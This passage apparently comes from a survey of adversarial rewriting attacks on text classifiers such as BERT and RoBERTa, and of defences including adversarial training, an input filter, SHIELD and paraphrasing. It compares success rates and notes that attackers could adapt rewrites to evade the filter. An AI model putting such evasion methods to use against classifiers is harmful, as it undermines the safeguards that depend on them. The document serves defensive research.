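Training on StyleAdv's examples seems to give the best protection, with gains of 24 points on attacked text, but some of that gain may come from learning wrong labels. Only about a third of the rewritten film reviews that fooled the model kept their original sentiment, so many of the others were mislabelled. A model that learns these labels will score higher on a test with the same kind of errors, while getting worse at recognising sentiment. BERT-base's score on ordinary reviews fell from 90.9% to 87.9%, which fits this explanation.

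Scores on attacked text can be misleading, as RoBERTa-large's results show. After training on rewrites from either SCPN or StyleAdv, it scored exactly 49.91% on ordinary reviews, which suggests it gave every review the same label. Such a classifier is useless, but it would still get about half of a balanced set of attacked reviews right, well above the working model's 28.0%. Wrong labels may have contributed to the collapse, but they probably weren't the only cause, since BERT-base trained on the same kinds of rewrites and lost at most three points.

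TPRL's gains were smaller but more believable. Across five classifiers, accuracy on its texts rose by an average of about eight points, and accuracy on ordinary text usually rose slightly too. It probably helped that Kassem and Saad discarded rewrites with a low mutual implication score and added few of the rest, an average of 359 to SST-2's 6,920 training reviews. Judges found that the sentiment had changed in 28% of TPRL's texts, so about 100 of the added reviews, or 1.4% of the training data, would have had a wrong label.

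Training on rewrites aimed at one classifier also helped others. BERT-large's accuracy on ordinary film reviews rose from 91.4% to 93.2% when it trained on texts written to fool RoBERTa-base. These results show transfer between classifiers, but they don't show whether a model trained on TPRL's texts would resist other attacks, such as PLAT or TextFooler.

### Cleaning up the input

A defender can also leave the classifier alone and change the text before classifying it. *R&R* tests a filter that deletes words which make a text much less probable, along with SHIELD, a defence that modifies the last layer of the classifier. These are the success rates against BERT:

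| Attack | News, no defence | News, filter | News, SHIELD | Fake news, no defence | Fake news, filter | Fake news, SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 16.8% | 6.2% | 8.2% | 29.9% | 13.8% | 16.7% |
| CLARE | 28.8% | 5.6% | 18.2% | 48.9% | 19.0% | 51.1% |
| R&R | 54.1% | 22.3% | 30.6% | 57.0% | 23.1% | 59.4% |

The filter stopped about 59% of R&R's successful attacks on both datasets, roughly the same proportion as for TextFooler. R&R still had more successes than TextFooler after filtering, mainly because it had more before. *R&R*'s conclusion that existing defences can't effectively stop its attack is therefore too pessimistic about the filter. SHIELD did much worse on fake news, where it stopped neither CLARE nor R&R.

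The comparison favours the filter, though, because the attacks ran against the undefended classifier and the filter then cleaned their output, whereas the attacks on SHIELD could adapt to that defence. An attacker who included the filter in the search could look for rewrites that survive it. The results also leave out how often the filter damages unaltered text. R&R makes such small edits that its results are only a rough guide to how the filter would do against rewritten sentences.

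Having a language model paraphrase every text before classification cleans the input more thoroughly. This should work well against odd words, since the paraphraser will probably replace "a impertinent odoriferous" comedy with something more ordinary. It should work less well against a fluent rewrite, because a faithful paraphrase of "has also somewhat plummeted" keeps the hedge, which may have caused the misclassification.

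Paraphrasing every input could also reduce accuracy, because a classifier can misclassify a paraphrase that wasn't designed to fool it. In Pfründer and colleagues' study, a detector that had caught the original invented stories missed more than a third of them in Llama's plain paraphrases. With that paraphraser as a defence, the detector would have missed those stories even without an attack. Retraining it on paraphrased stories might help it catch some of them.
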